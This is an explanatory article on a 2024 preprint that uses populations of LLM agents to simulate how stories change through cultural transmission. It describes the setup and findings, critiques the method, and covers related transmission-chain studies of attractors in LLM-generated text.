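# "Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models": the 2024 framework paper by Perez, Moulin-Frier and colleagues

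## The paper's proposal and the field it draws on

*Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* is a research paper that seven authors posted in March 2024 with open-source software. They propose using large language models (LLMs) to study how culture changes as it passes from one individual to the next. Culture here means any socially transmitted information, such as stories, beliefs, skills or norms. An LLM is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to a prompt. Each member of a simulated population is an agent, which is one instance of an LLM with its own prompt. The agents receive stories from one another and write new ones, and the researchers track how the stories change.

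The first author, Jérémy Perez, had enrolled as a doctoral student at Bordeaux less than six months earlier, on 20 September 2023, according to the thesis plan, *Relier la théorie de l'évolution culturelle aux concepts et modèles de l'intelligence artificielle*. Perez worked in Flowers, a team at the Bordeaux centre of Inria, the French national research institute for computer science. The last author, Clément Moulin-Frier, supervised the thesis. The other authors are Corentin Léger, Marcela Ovando Tellez, Chris Foulon, Joan Dussauld and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who also belonged to Flowers.

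The work began at Hack1Robo, a hackathon that mixes art, artificial intelligence, robotics and cognitive science, as *Artificial Diagnosis*, a news item from the Bordeaux neuroscience institute IMN, explains. Moulin-Frier helped to found the hackathon and to organise its June 2023, February 2024 and November 2024 editions, each with 40 to 80 participants. *Emergent communication through curiosity-driven multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Inria's report on a research project he led, gives those figures. The paper appeared in March 2024, so it must have grown out of the June 2023 or February 2024 edition.

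The paper seems to have no journal version. Perez and colleagues posted it on the preprint server arXiv, and Léger wrote on a web page for the paper that the team was preparing it for a conference. Perez presented the work on 11 September 2024 at the Cultural Evolution Society's conference in Durham, England. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the paper only as a preprint on its page for Perez, last updated on 3 February 2026. dblp could miss an article published outside that field, but Inria also lists the paper only as "submitted to Philosophical Transactions", a Royal Society journal. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovac and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with separate experiments and a partly different list of authors, was published at a major machine-learning conference.

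### Cultural evolution in outline

Cultural evolution means the change of culture over time, and also the field that studies its causes. Researchers in the field borrow from biology because culture, like a species, undergoes what *Cultural evolution: a review of theoretical challenges* calls "descent with modification". Italian and Spanish, for example, both descend from Latin, and each has changed from it.

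A process is evolutionary in this sense if it has variation, transmission and selection. *Machine culture* (2023), by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, defines these properties for culture. Variation is the existence of different cultural traits in a population. Transmission is the passing of cultural information between individuals, for instance by observation or teaching. Selection makes some traits more common and others rarer because people adopt them at different rates. The article's examples come from Europe between 1300 and 1600. Contact with Chinese technology brought in gunpowder, a new variant. The printing press changed transmission. The Renaissance taste for Classical ideals changed selection by altering which available ideas people adopted.

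People have transmission biases, which are systematic tendencies to copy some cultural variants, or some people, more than others. A content bias is a tendency to copy material because of what it contains. For example, a rumour about a poisoned well travels further than one about a well with good water. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, list negative, social and threat-related information among the kinds that people favour. A prestige bias is a tendency to copy people with high status, as when a young cook copies a celebrated chef's whole routine, including the habits that do nothing for the food. A learner with a conformist bias adopts the majority's habit more often than the size of the majority alone would predict.

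A few symbols are enough to turn conformist bias into a model. Let p be the share of a population that tells a certain story with a happy ending. Each newcomer listens to three tellers at random and adopts the ending that at least two of them used. In the next generation the share is

p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³,

where p³ is the chance that all three tellers used the happy ending and 3p²(1 − p) the chance that exactly two did. From a start of 60 per cent, the happy ending climbs to about 65, then 72, then 80 per cent. Nobody in this small model likes happy endings better. The majority grows because it is a majority.

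### Two schools

The 2024 paper sorts the field's theorists into two schools. The "Californian" school, whose founding texts are by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, emphasizes selection. In this view, people copy fairly faithfully but choose what and whom to copy, and the transmission biases just described mostly explain what becomes common. For example, a tale becomes common because people keep passing it on rather than the many others in circulation.

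The "Parisian" school, which goes back to the anthropologist Dan Sperber, rejects copying as the starting point. Someone who retells a story rebuilds it from a partial memory and fills the gaps with expectations. Sperber and his followers hold that the resulting changes are not random, since random changes would roughly cancel out in a large population. Human minds share many dispositions, so different tellers change a story in the same direction, towards what the school calls an attractor. An attractor is a form or value towards which different texts converge as they are repeatedly retold.

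In a 2015 study that the paper cites, Helena Miton, Nicolas Claidière and Hugo Mercier asked why so many unrelated societies have practised bloodletting. The prestige of Western physicians could not explain the practice in cultures that had never heard of them, so they proposed that the idea of letting something bad out of the body appeals to people everywhere. When they had Americans pass stories along a chain, a story about an accidental cut could turn into one about bloodletting. The story changed as people retold it, without any teller having to choose between a bloodletting version and a rival.

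The two accounts are compatible, and Brinkmann and colleagues allow for both when they write that selection and differences in the fidelity of transmission can each alter how common a trait is. But both processes can produce the same result. Suppose that a hundred villages all end up with a version in which the youngest brother wins. Listeners may have preferred that version to its competitors, or tellers may have drifted into it independently. Researchers cannot tell which happened by surveying the villages. They need to observe the retelling as it happens or simulate it.

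### Why a language model

Simulation had been more useful to one school than to the other. In agent-based models, large-scale patterns arise from the local interactions of many simple agents. These agents traditionally follow hand-coded rules and exchange abstract information, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and they have no background knowledge comparable to an LLM's. These limits hardly matter for studying conformity, prestige or the shape of a social network, because the modeller only needs to know who copies whom.

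An attractor can go into such a model too, as long as the trait is a number. Say that each retelling moves the length of a story, x, a fixed fraction c of the way towards a favoured length a:

x′ = x + c(a − x).

With a = 150 words and c = 0.2, a story of 400 words shrinks to 350, then 310, then 278. The modeller chose 150 before the run, so the run can't be used to discover what length stories tend towards. Little of what matters in a story can be expressed as a number anyway. To simulate how a teller drops a minor character, supplies a missing motive or turns a stranger into a wolf, the modeller would need a rule containing much of what people know about strangers, wolves and stories. Perez and the co-authors claim only that such effects have been "more complex to capture" with agent-based and formal models, which is consistent with the existing formal work on attraction.

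Their remedy is to have an LLM retell the stories. Perez explains why in the thesis plan: LLMs "take cultural content as input and output new cultural content", and their training teaches them to mimic how people make such changes. Instead of writing a transformation rule, the researcher gives the agent an instruction, called the transformation prompt, for what to do with the stories it receives. How the agent changes the stories then also depends on what the model learned from human text. Users of the software can also set the agents' personalities and the network structure, which determines which agents receive whose stories, so the other school's variables remain available.

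This makes the assumptions harder to see and change. The one in the equation for story length is crude but explicit, while the corresponding ones in an LLM are contained in billions of numerical parameters that nobody chose one by one. A researcher who finds that stories drift towards some form has found an attractor of that model under that prompt. The simulation cannot show whether people would drift the same way.

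### Two aims that need different evidence

The paper gives two distinct reasons for building such populations. One is to learn about human culture. In the abstract, Perez and colleagues call these models a useful approximation of human cultural dynamics, while in the closing discussion they write of generating hypotheses about human cultural evolution. The claim about hypotheses is much easier to defend, because a hypothesis can come from any source as long as someone then tests it on people. The claim about approximation holds only if the models come close to human dynamics, which researchers can establish only by comparing them with human participants doing the same task.

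Perez, Moulin-Frier and colleagues list several limitations that bear on this first aim. LLMs may miss aspects of non-Western cultures and may play their assigned characters poorly. The agents also have no physical surroundings, whereas human culture is shaped by its environment. Their example is that ecological and historical context predicts belief in moralising gods with high accuracy. Finally, the agents' personalities stay fixed, whereas human personality and culture shape each other.

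The gap identified in the preprint concerns transformations that come from evolved cognitive mechanisms, the dispositions that people are supposed to share. In the abstract of the later Durham talk, Perez (2024) instead stressed how personality, background and cultural context make individuals treat the same information differently, and proposed studying this with role-playing LLMs. According to the abstract, LLMs simulate characters with "quite satisfying accuracy". That claim is in tension with the preprint's warning about role-play, and the new emphasis makes the first aim depend more on an ability that Perez and colleagues had themselves questioned.

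The other aim is to understand the culture that machines make, on the grounds that artificial agents will play a growing part in cultural evolution. An LLM doesn't have to resemble a person for this purpose. If a model neglects non-Western traditions, it is a flawed stand-in for humanity, but researchers studying machine-made culture can simply record the neglect as a finding. They do need evidence that a result holds across different models and prompts, and that the simulated exchanges resemble those between real systems. A result from one small model in 2024 could suggest good hypotheses about people and still reveal little about the agents that companies deploy later.

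### The link to "Machine culture"

The second aim builds on the article by Brinkmann and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023, a few months before the preprint. Its fifteen authors included Oudeyer and Maxime Derex, a specialist in human cultural evolution who co-directs Perez's thesis and is thanked in the 2024 paper for discussions. Brinkmann and colleagues define machine culture as "culture mediated or generated by machines" and argue that intelligent machines are changing variation, transmission and selection at the same time.

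Their best-documented case of variation is the board game Go. The quality of professional players' decisions, as scored by a superhuman program, barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Players adopted some of AlphaGo's moves and also began to develop moves that neither earlier players nor AlphaGo had made. The article's example of transmission is chatbots, which people now learn from much as they would from a teacher or a book. Its example of selection is recommender systems, which influence what people see and whom they follow. In nearly all these examples, one of the parties is human. The same is true of a later study in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), which examines when people adopt strategies that machines discovered and keep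 them as lasting knowledge.

Perez and colleagues leave humans out and study populations of LLMs alone, which narrows the subject but makes a controlled experiment possible. Brinkmann and colleagues also give the best reason to study a population rather than a single model: the effects of biases on culture tend to strengthen through repeated transmission. A slant too slight to notice in one answer may dominate after twenty retellings. Brinkmann and colleagues add that when humans and machines have different biases, information passing between them is more likely to get lost, though a society with both may be able to preserve a wider range of cultural products. A simulation with only LLMs can test the claim about repeated transmission but not the claims about mixing humans and machines.

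### Where it fits in Moulin-Frier's research

LLMs were a late addition to the research programme that produced the paper. The French National Research Agency helped to fund the work through ECOCURL, a project led by Moulin-Frier. According to Inria, ECOCURL aimed to discover how complex communication emerges in populations of artificial agents, and how it could in turn help them acquire an open-ended repertoire of cooperative skills. The agents were to learn by reinforcement, through trial, error and reward, with a form of built-in curiosity that leads them to set their own goals. Language was supposed to emerge during the simulation rather than be supplied ready-made.

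Two developments changed the plan. First, cultural evolution became a central topic in artificial intelligence and in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in simulation, which led to the collaboration with Derex. Moulin-Frier had already brought cultural dynamics into his own framework in his 2022 habilitation, the French qualification for supervising research, as one driver of open-ended learning alongside environmental, adaptive and multi-agent dynamics. Then LLMs provided agents that could already combine words into new meanings. Members of the project had been studying networks of learning agents since 2022, and had found that groups innovate better when their members alternate between working in small clusters and sharing with everyone than when all members are always connected. With populations of LLMs, they could study similar questions in agents that use ordinary language.

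The project report acknowledges the drawbacks of this shortcut. LLM agents are "disembodied", and their skill with language comes from training on text, not from acting in an environment, which is the process ECOCURL was meant to explain. A population of LLMs can therefore show what happens to stories once language exists, but not how agents without a language might develop one. The report leaves open how to reconcile the two approaches.

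The first line of research in Perez's thesis plan applies concepts and methods from cultural evolution to populations of artificial agents, and the 2024 paper belongs to it. The other lines concern computational models of curiosity and empirical tests of those models. Moulin-Frier moved in 2025 to BioTiC, an Inria team in Lyon, and turned towards computational biology while continuing to work with Flowers on biological and cultural evolution. The ECOCURL report proposes populations that mix humans with LLMs as the natural next step for research on machine culture. Its questions are whether such groups would settle on the same attractors as groups of only humans or only LLMs, and which network structures and transmission biases would keep their culture from becoming uniform, polarised or less accurate.

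## How the simulation works and what it found

Before a run of the simulation, the researcher sets the number of agents and generations, chooses whose stories each agent receives, and writes the prompts. In three of the four studies in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, a run had ten agents and ten generations, so it produced a hundred stories.

In the first generation, every agent gets the same initialization prompt, such as "Tell me a story", and writes a story. In each later generation, an agent's prompt consists of the transformation prompt followed by the stories that its neighbours in the network wrote in the previous generation, and the agent writes one new story. If the researcher has given an agent a personality, each of its prompts begins with a line such as "You are very imaginative".

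The agents have no memory. Each prompt contains the neighbours' latest stories but not the agent's own, so an agent keeps only its position in the network, and sometimes a personality, from one generation to the next.

Users can set all this up in a web interface without writing code, or from the command line. The program sends its prompts to a web address for an LLM. According to Flowers Team's *LLM-Culture*, the project's code page, the model can run on the user's own computer or on a remote service.

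The team produced all the published results with MistralOrca, a version of the seven-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B further trained to follow instructions. The French company Mistral AI made Mistral-7B, though the paper's appendix credits it to OpenAI. The team ran a compressed copy that stores most parameters in about four bits each, which saves memory but loses some precision. MistralOrca is a small model from 2023, and other models might retell the same stories quite differently, but the paper includes no comparison between models.

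### Measuring how alike two stories are

To compare stories, the software first turns each one into a list of word weights, using a method called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). A word weighs more if the story uses it often, and less if many other stories also contain it. In the default version of scikit-learn, the programming library that the team used, the weight is

w = f × (ln((1 + n)/(1 + d)) + 1),

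where f is how often the word occurs in the story, n is the number of stories and d is the number of stories containing the word. The similarity of stories a and b is the cosine of the angle between their two lists:

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

The result is 0 if the stories share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

The three-word stories "wolf eats girl" and "wolf eats grandmother" share two words, so if every word has equal weight, their similarity is 2/(√3 × √3), or 0.67. "Beast devours child" is a fair paraphrase of the first story but shares no words with it, so it scores 0. "Girl eats wolf" scores 1 against the first story because the method ignores word order.

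This measure tracks shared vocabulary, although Perez and colleagues call it semantic similarity. Where the paper reports that stories became more alike, the stories came to use more of the same words. Their plots probably became more alike too, but the score would not reflect a plot that several agents told in different words, and stock phrases could raise it.

From these comparisons, the software computes three averages: how similar a generation's stories are to each other, to the previous generation's stories, and to the first generation's. It also estimates how positive, subjective and creative the stories are. The paper plots these estimates but draws no conclusions from them.

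### Fifty retellings in a row

The first study used a single chain of fifty agents without personalities. The first agent had to imagine telling a story to its child. Each later agent received the previous agent's story, presented as one it had heard in childhood, and had to tell that story to its own child.

The story changed in bursts, between which the agents passed it on unchanged for a while. Perez and colleagues compare this with earlier research that found similar leaps in human culture, for example in online programming contests. Some words, such as "magic", lasted almost the whole chain, while others, such as "learn", disappeared after the first few generations. From generation 14 to generation 41, the stories stayed in one region of the similarity graph, which the researchers interpret as a possible attractor.

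Both observations have simpler explanations. The prompt encourages copying, and frequent copying is enough to produce bursts and pauses. Suppose each retelling has a nine in ten chance of leaving the story intact. Changes would then come ten retellings apart on average, but about one gap in eight would last twenty retellings or more. A graph of this process would also show long pauses and sudden jumps.

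A single chain has only one starting point, so it cannot show different texts converging on an attractor. Faithful copying could also have kept the story stable for 28 generations. To distinguish an attractor from faithful copying, researchers need many chains that begin with different stories. The follow-up, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, uses this approach to formally measure attractor strength.

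### Three networks

The second study compared three network structures. In a fully connected network, every agent reads every other agent's story. In a circle, each agent reads only the stories of the two beside it. A caveman network consists of tightly linked groups, called cliques, with few links between them. The study used two cliques of five agents. Agents received the default transformation prompt, CombineTwo, an instruction to "Pick the two stories you prefer" and combine them, which allows selection as well as transformation.

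Over the generations, stories in all three networks became more similar to others in the same generation and to those in the previous one, and less similar to those in the first. This happened fastest in the fully connected network and slowest in the circle. Perez and colleagues present this result as a replication of earlier models and experiments, which found that information spreads faster, and diversity falls, in networks with a short average path length.

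The path length between two agents is the number of links on the shortest route from one to the other. In the fully connected network it is always 1. In a circle of ten, each agent has two others at each distance from one to four and one at distance five, so the average is 25/9, or about 2.8. The standard caveman network, as NetworkX's *connected_caveman_graph* defines it, starts from separate cliques and redirects one link in each towards the next clique. With two cliques of five, the average path length is about 1.8.

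| Network | Average path length | Stories each agent reads | Homogenisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 | 9 | fastest |
| Caveman, two cliques | about 1.8 | 4 on average | intermediate |
| Circle | about 2.8 | 2 | slowest |

Path length puts the networks in the right order, but so does the number of stories each agent reads. An agent in the circle has to combine the only two stories it gets. An agent in the fully connected network chooses two out of nine, and any two agents share eight of their nine stories. The agents are all copies of one model with the same prompt, so they may well prefer the same two stories. If they do, the population will converge within a few generations for reasons that have little to do with path length.

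If agents in the circle read only their neighbours' stories, as the paper describes, those in even-numbered seats always take their material from those in odd-numbered seats, and vice versa. A circle of ten therefore contains two lines of descent that never mix. In any generation, 25 of the 45 pairs of stories have no common ancestor, and this alone would keep the average similarity down.

A larger population would allow a cleaner test. A researcher could arrange a hundred agents in a ring and let each read the stories of the two nearest agents on either side, which gives an average path length of almost 13. Rewiring the links at random, while still giving every agent four neighbours, would lower that average to below four. Because each agent reads the same number of stories in both networks, that number could not explain any difference in how fast the stories converge.

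The CombineTwo prompt alone was also likely to cause some convergence. If each story were a number, and each new story the average of two unrelated earlier ones, the variance would halve with every generation. This is a simplification, partly because the model adds new material as it writes, but an instruction to blend tends to make a population more uniform whether people or machines follow it. The differences between the networks are therefore more informative than the general trend.

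### Prompts and personalities

In the third study, the team kept the population fully connected and varied the transformation prompt. Besides CombineTwo, they tested MinorChanges (alter one of the stories slightly), Repeat (choose one and repeat it) and MaximizeDifference (write a story as different as possible from those received). Repeat produced high similarity within and between generations, while MaximizeDifference produced low similarity. Stories within a generation grew more alike over time under every prompt except MaximizeDifference, and stories moved away from the first generation under every prompt except Repeat. Under MaximizeDifference, they kept moving away after the second generation, even though the agents in that generation had already been told to make their stories as different as possible from the first generation's.

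This shows mainly that the model could follow instructions. The growing uniformity under Repeat doesn't require the agents to have preferences. If each agent copied a random neighbour's story, two agents would pick the same story with probability 8/81, about 10 per cent. After nine rounds, about 61 per cent of all pairs of stories would be copies of the same original. The paper has no such baseline, so readers cannot tell how much the LLM contributed beyond random copying.

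The fourth study varied the agents' personalities. In one population, every agent's prompt began with an instruction to "pretend that you are a very creative person". In a second, every agent was told to pretend not to be very creative. A third was split evenly between the two, and a fourth had no personality prompts. The uncreative populations had higher similarity than the creative ones on all three averages. The mixed population seemed closer to the creative one than the uncreative one, so Perez and colleagues suggest that a mixed group's culture may not reflect the proportions of personalities in it.

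One possible reason is that in a fully connected network, everyone reads the creative agents' stories in the next round, so even an uncreative agent has unusual material to combine. But part of the effect may be arithmetic. With five agents of each kind, only 10 of the 45 pairs in a generation consist of two uncreative agents. If a creative agent's story differs from everyone else's, the other 35 pairs all have low similarity, and the average similarity will be close to that of the creative population even if neither group influences the other.

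The last three studies had five runs per condition. Their graphs show averages and standard deviations, but the paper reports no significance tests. Perez and colleagues write that they would need more simulations to draw conclusions about the personalities.

### Can known patterns validate the method?

In the discussion, Perez and colleagues argue that LLM populations are "an adequate tool for generating hypotheses" about human culture because the simulations replicate several findings about cultural evolution. They then call the results preliminary and mainly a "proof of concept", which the evidence supports much better than the first claim.

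The replicated patterns don't show that an LLM changes the content of a story as people do, and that possibility was the reason for using one. Simple rules for copying and blending can produce pauses, leaps and growing uniformity, and earlier models without LLMs had already produced the network effect.

The wider field has the same problem. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies that used interacting LLM agents to simulate human social behaviour. The 2024 paper was not among them. For validation, 14 of the studies relied mainly on comparison with well-known social patterns, and 15 relied on subjective assessment alone. Most of the studies used a single simulation run, which Larooij and Törnberg liken to drawing general conclusions from one case.

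As a minimal standard, they propose that evidence should concern the mechanism or outcome the model is meant to explain and come from human data or preregistered experimental benchmarks, and that results should hold over several runs. The 2024 paper does better than most of the field on repeated runs, with five per condition in three of its four studies. But it compares none of its stories with human retellings, and its measure of shared words cannot show whether the language model changes stories as people do.

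Larooij and Törnberg also warn of data leakage, meaning that an LLM may reproduce a published finding because its training data included scientific literature describing it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this objection to an experiment in which pairs of LLMs played a classic naming game. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, conceded that contamination may hinder certain experiments but denied that it rules out studying genuinely emergent dynamics among LLMs. The objection has little force against the 2024 network result, because none of the prompts mentions a network and the two stories an agent is given to combine don't reveal that it is part of a circle. Leakage is a greater worry for the long chain, because the model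 could have more or less memorised the story that the agents kept returning to.

Another concern is that LLM agents differ too little from one another. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, describe them as acting like an "average persona". In one of their examples, GPT-4 and human players favoured the same numbers in a game, but GPT-4 chose the less popular numbers much less often. Fewer than half of the 21 studies they reviewed explicitly assessed how much behaviour varied, and most of those that did found less variation than among people. A population of near-identical agents may converge much faster than a human group would, so the speeds in the 2024 paper are weak evidence about people. The ranking of the networks is a safer result because it is a qualitative, group-level pattern, the kind of claim Wu and colleagues would limit researchers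 to when variation is too low.

An LLM may not be the right tool for all four studies. In *Too Human to Model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025) argue that wordy, realistic agents can hide the mechanism that a model should make clear. They recommend LLM agents for problems where language and meaning are central and system-wide patterns are not the focus. By that standard, retelling stories is a good subject, but the network study would probably have been clearer with simple agents following explicit rules.

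In the preprint of their review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg doubted that simulations with LLM agents would suit either realistic or deliberately simple modelling, though they thought such agents might open up the study of narrative. In the journal version, which is milder, they suggest using the simulations in early-stage theorising, as exploratory tools that complement other methods, which is close to what Perez and colleagues had in mind.

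Among the limitations that Perez and colleagues list, their doubt about role-play is the most relevant to these results, because a model told to act uncreative may not behave like an uncreative person. To reduce the Western slant of the training data, they suggest using models with more representative data, such as BLOOM, whose training text covers 46 languages. They also propose adding a physical environment and letting personalities change, which they think would help model polarisation.

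A useful source of hypotheses should produce ones that are right more often than guesses. The paper's replications cannot test this, because researchers already knew the patterns. The mixed population offers a better test, since it suggests that a human group with only half its members inventive might produce stories almost as varied as a group in which everyone is. Researchers could check this by sorting people by a creativity test, having them retell stories in groups, and comparing the uncreative members of mixed groups with those in entirely uncreative groups.

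## Experiments that pass a text along a chain of models

In a transmission chain, each participant receives the previous one's text and passes on a new version. Because each participant sees only one text, researchers can study the effect of retelling without the effects of network structure or of choosing between rival versions. They can watch small changes add up or cancel out. If each retelling moved a text 3 per cent of the remaining distance towards some favoured form, fifty retellings would cover 78 per cent of the original distance.

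Chains therefore suit the Parisian school's question about attractors but leave out most of what interests the Californian school. A form that survives retelling might still lose to a competitor in a population where agents can choose. The models in a chain also don't learn from each other, unlike those in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which are retrained in every generation.

### Human biases in ChatGPT's summaries

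Acerbi and Stubbersfield took the materials for their 2023 experiments from five published studies of human participants. They asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to summarise and shorten a story, gave it the resulting summary with the same instruction, and then repeated this once more with the second summary. They ran five of these three-step chains per experiment and measured how much of each kind of information remained.

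In all five experiments, ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people had. It kept more details that fitted gender stereotypes (a wife cooking for her husband's boss) than details that didn't (the same wife going out for drinks with friends). It kept more negative events than positive ones, and more about an affair with a professor than about the weather. Ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, mostly became negative ones. Warnings that a product could cause injury outlasted milder complaints. In two invented creation myths, ChatGPT favoured negative events, social information and biological oddities such as hairs that turn into spiders. The advantage of the favoured content ranged from about 6 percentage points for stereotypes to 52 for threats.

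ChatGPT also differed from people in two ways. It kept gossip better than other social information, whereas people had kept both equally well. It also favoured stereotypical details from the first step, whereas people had at first favoured details that broke the stereotype and came to favour stereotypical ones only later in the chain.

ChatGPT's biases therefore run in the same direction as people's, but probably for different reasons. People in such experiments usually write from memory, whereas ChatGPT had the text in front of it and was told to shorten it. Acerbi and Stubbersfield trace its biases to the training text, which people had already filtered by writing down and passing on what appealed to them. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, concludes from this that the biases psychologists see in the laboratory must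 also operate in the wider culture that produced the training text. This argument treats the LLM as a record of human culture, which is easier to justify than treating it as a substitute for a human participant.

The evidence that LLMs can substitute for human participants is thin. Three-step chains are standard in human research, but *From Storytelling to Facebook*, an experiment with 1,080 people, used 120 chains for each bias, compared with five here. *Bias Cascade* (Yao, 2026), a later test of LLMs on 30 social experiments based on classic human studies, also counts against substitution. The best model scored 0.847 at predicting the direction of an effect, but only 0.453 when agents had to produce the effect by acting out the experiment.

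Most of the change in ChatGPT's stories happened in the first step, as it had in the human experiments. Acerbi and Stubbersfield concluded that a single summary was enough to reveal the biases and suggested that other instructions might produce more change along the chain.

### Fifty steps with six models

In the telephone-game study, Perez and colleagues tried other instructions and much longer chains. They used six models released in 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B from Meta, and Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B from Mistral AI. All the agents in a chain shared one model and one of three tasks:

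- Rephrase: reword the text without changing its meaning.
- Take inspiration: write a new, original text inspired by the one received.
- Continue: carry on from the text received.

The 20 starting texts were ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments, all written by people. Five runs of each combination produced 1,800 chains of fifty steps. Software scored every text for toxicity (the estimated probability that it is rude or disrespectful), positivity (from −1 to 1), difficulty (roughly the years of schooling a reader needs) and length in characters.

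One starting text was a furious comment to someone who had accused the writer of lying. After fifty rephrasings by GPT-3.5, it was a civil two-sentence note ending the friendship. With the instruction "Take inspiration", it became a short essay on authentic relationships, and with "Continue", it became a farewell to a dear friend who had died.

### Position and strength of an attractor

To measure this kind of drift, Perez and colleagues compared the value of a property in the starting text with its value fifty steps later. For each combination of model, task and property, they fitted a straight line to the 100 chains:

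final = I + s × initial.

The slope s is the share of an initial difference that remains at the end. If s is 0.2, two texts that start one point apart finish 0.2 points apart on average.

The method then assumes that another fifty steps would have the same effect again. A value x* that no longer changes must satisfy x* = I + s × x*, so

x* = I/(1 − s).

This is the attractor's position. Subtracting x* from both sides of the fitted line gives final − x* = s × (initial − x*). Each block of fifty steps therefore multiplies the distance to the attractor by s, and after k blocks

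xₖ = x* + sᵏ(x₀ − x*).

The strength is 1 − s, the share of the remaining distance to the position that a text covers in one block. Suppose that for positivity I = 0.4 and s = 0.2. The position is then 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and the strength is 0.8. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 moves to 0.3 in the first block of fifty steps, to 0.46 in the second and to 0.492 in the third.

This is the earlier equation for story length with 1 − s in place of c, except that the favoured value and the pull towards it come from the data. As a check, Perez and colleagues estimated the attractors from the first ten steps alone and compared them by eye with the texts at step fifty. The texts had shifted in the predicted direction.

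### What made the pull stronger

Attractors were stronger in looser tasks, and stronger for toxicity than for the other properties. The table gives 95 per cent credible intervals, which very probably contain the true differences in strength.

| Comparison | Difference in strength |
|---|---|
| Continue minus Rephrase | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Continue minus Take inspiration | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Take inspiration minus Rephrase | 0.04 to 0.24 |
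| Toxicity minus positivity | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity minus difficulty | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity minus length | 0.24 to 0.47 |

The result for Continue partly follows from the design. Each agent passes on only its own continuation, so only the first agent sees the starting text, which can hardly influence the fiftieth text. A further experiment with Llama3-8B avoids this problem by keeping the Take inspiration task and varying the requested changes from "very minor" to "radical". For every property except length, attraction grew as the model was given more freedom. This is fairly convincing evidence that looser tasks strengthen attraction, at least for that model.

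For toxicity, the attractor's position was close to zero under every model and task. The estimate of its strength depends heavily on the five social media comments, since news articles and abstracts are rarely toxic to begin with.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, had a similar effect to loosening the task. In Llama3-8B, it strengthened attraction under Rephrase and Take inspiration but not under Continue, perhaps because Continue already gave the model so much freedom. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in chains of translations, where controlling the temperature and restricting the prompt reduced the distortion but did not prevent it.

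Perez and colleagues studied fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and suit its users, by comparing Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B with their base versions. The fine-tuned models drifted towards shorter and more difficult texts than the base models did. Attraction towards a particular level was stronger for toxicity and weaker for difficulty than in the base models. Both versions drifted towards nearly the same levels of toxicity and positivity.

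### When one fixed point is the wrong description

When s lies between −1 and 1, repeatedly multiplying by s shrinks any distance towards zero, so the formula yields an attractor. All the fitted lines met this condition, and Perez and colleagues conclude that every combination has a theoretical attractor. However, the condition is easy to meet. If fifty steps scattered texts at random over the whole scale, regardless of where they began, s would be about 0 and the strength about 1, the value for an ideal attractor. Strength measures how little the final texts depend on their starting points. A researcher has to look at the final distribution to learn whether the texts also gathered in one place.

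For the two Llama3 models, the final positivity scores had two peaks. If half the texts finished at −0.9 and half at 0.9, whatever their starting point, the formula would put the attractor at 0, where there are no texts. Such systems may commonly have several end points. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes an experiment in which 700 loops, each turning text into images and back, ended in just 12 visual motifs.

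An attractor can also be a cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase texts fifteen times in a row. The models tended to alternate between two groups of similar wordings, so each paraphrase resembled the one two steps earlier. Comparing texts fifty steps apart would not distinguish such a cycle from a text that had stopped changing, because fifty is an even number. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found that some chains soon repeat themselves exactly, while others still produce new sentences after fifty steps, especially when the model samples its words at random. A chain can settle at one level of positivity while its wording keeps changing, so an attractor in the telephone-game study applies to only one property of a text.

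### A hundred steps, then human readers

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran chains twice as long and gave the results to people. They used a single, newer model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, and told each agent to share "the important parts of this information" with the next. After 100 steps, the model rewrote the message for a human reader. They ran each condition 100 times.

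Their best evidence for an attractor concerns certainty. They wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from extremely tentative to absurdly sure. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, the tentative texts had become firmer and the confident ones milder, and the ten averages were all around 4.4. Their spread had shrunk from 4.81 to 0.60 points, which corresponds to a slope of roughly 0.12 and an attractor strength of 0.88. Texts on one topic therefore converged from different starting points, which the 2024 paper's single chain of fifty agents could not show.

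In another study, by Ghafouri and Ferrara, a 195-word news article about library renovations shrank to about 50 words. Of the 26 details tracked, 8.8 survived on average, and most of the losses came in the first twenty steps. The name of the city always survived, while half the hedging phrases were gone after one step. The instruction to pick out the important parts must be partly responsible, since following it shortens the text. Instructions about accuracy can also hide a model's own bias, so *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) drops them all from its telephone game.

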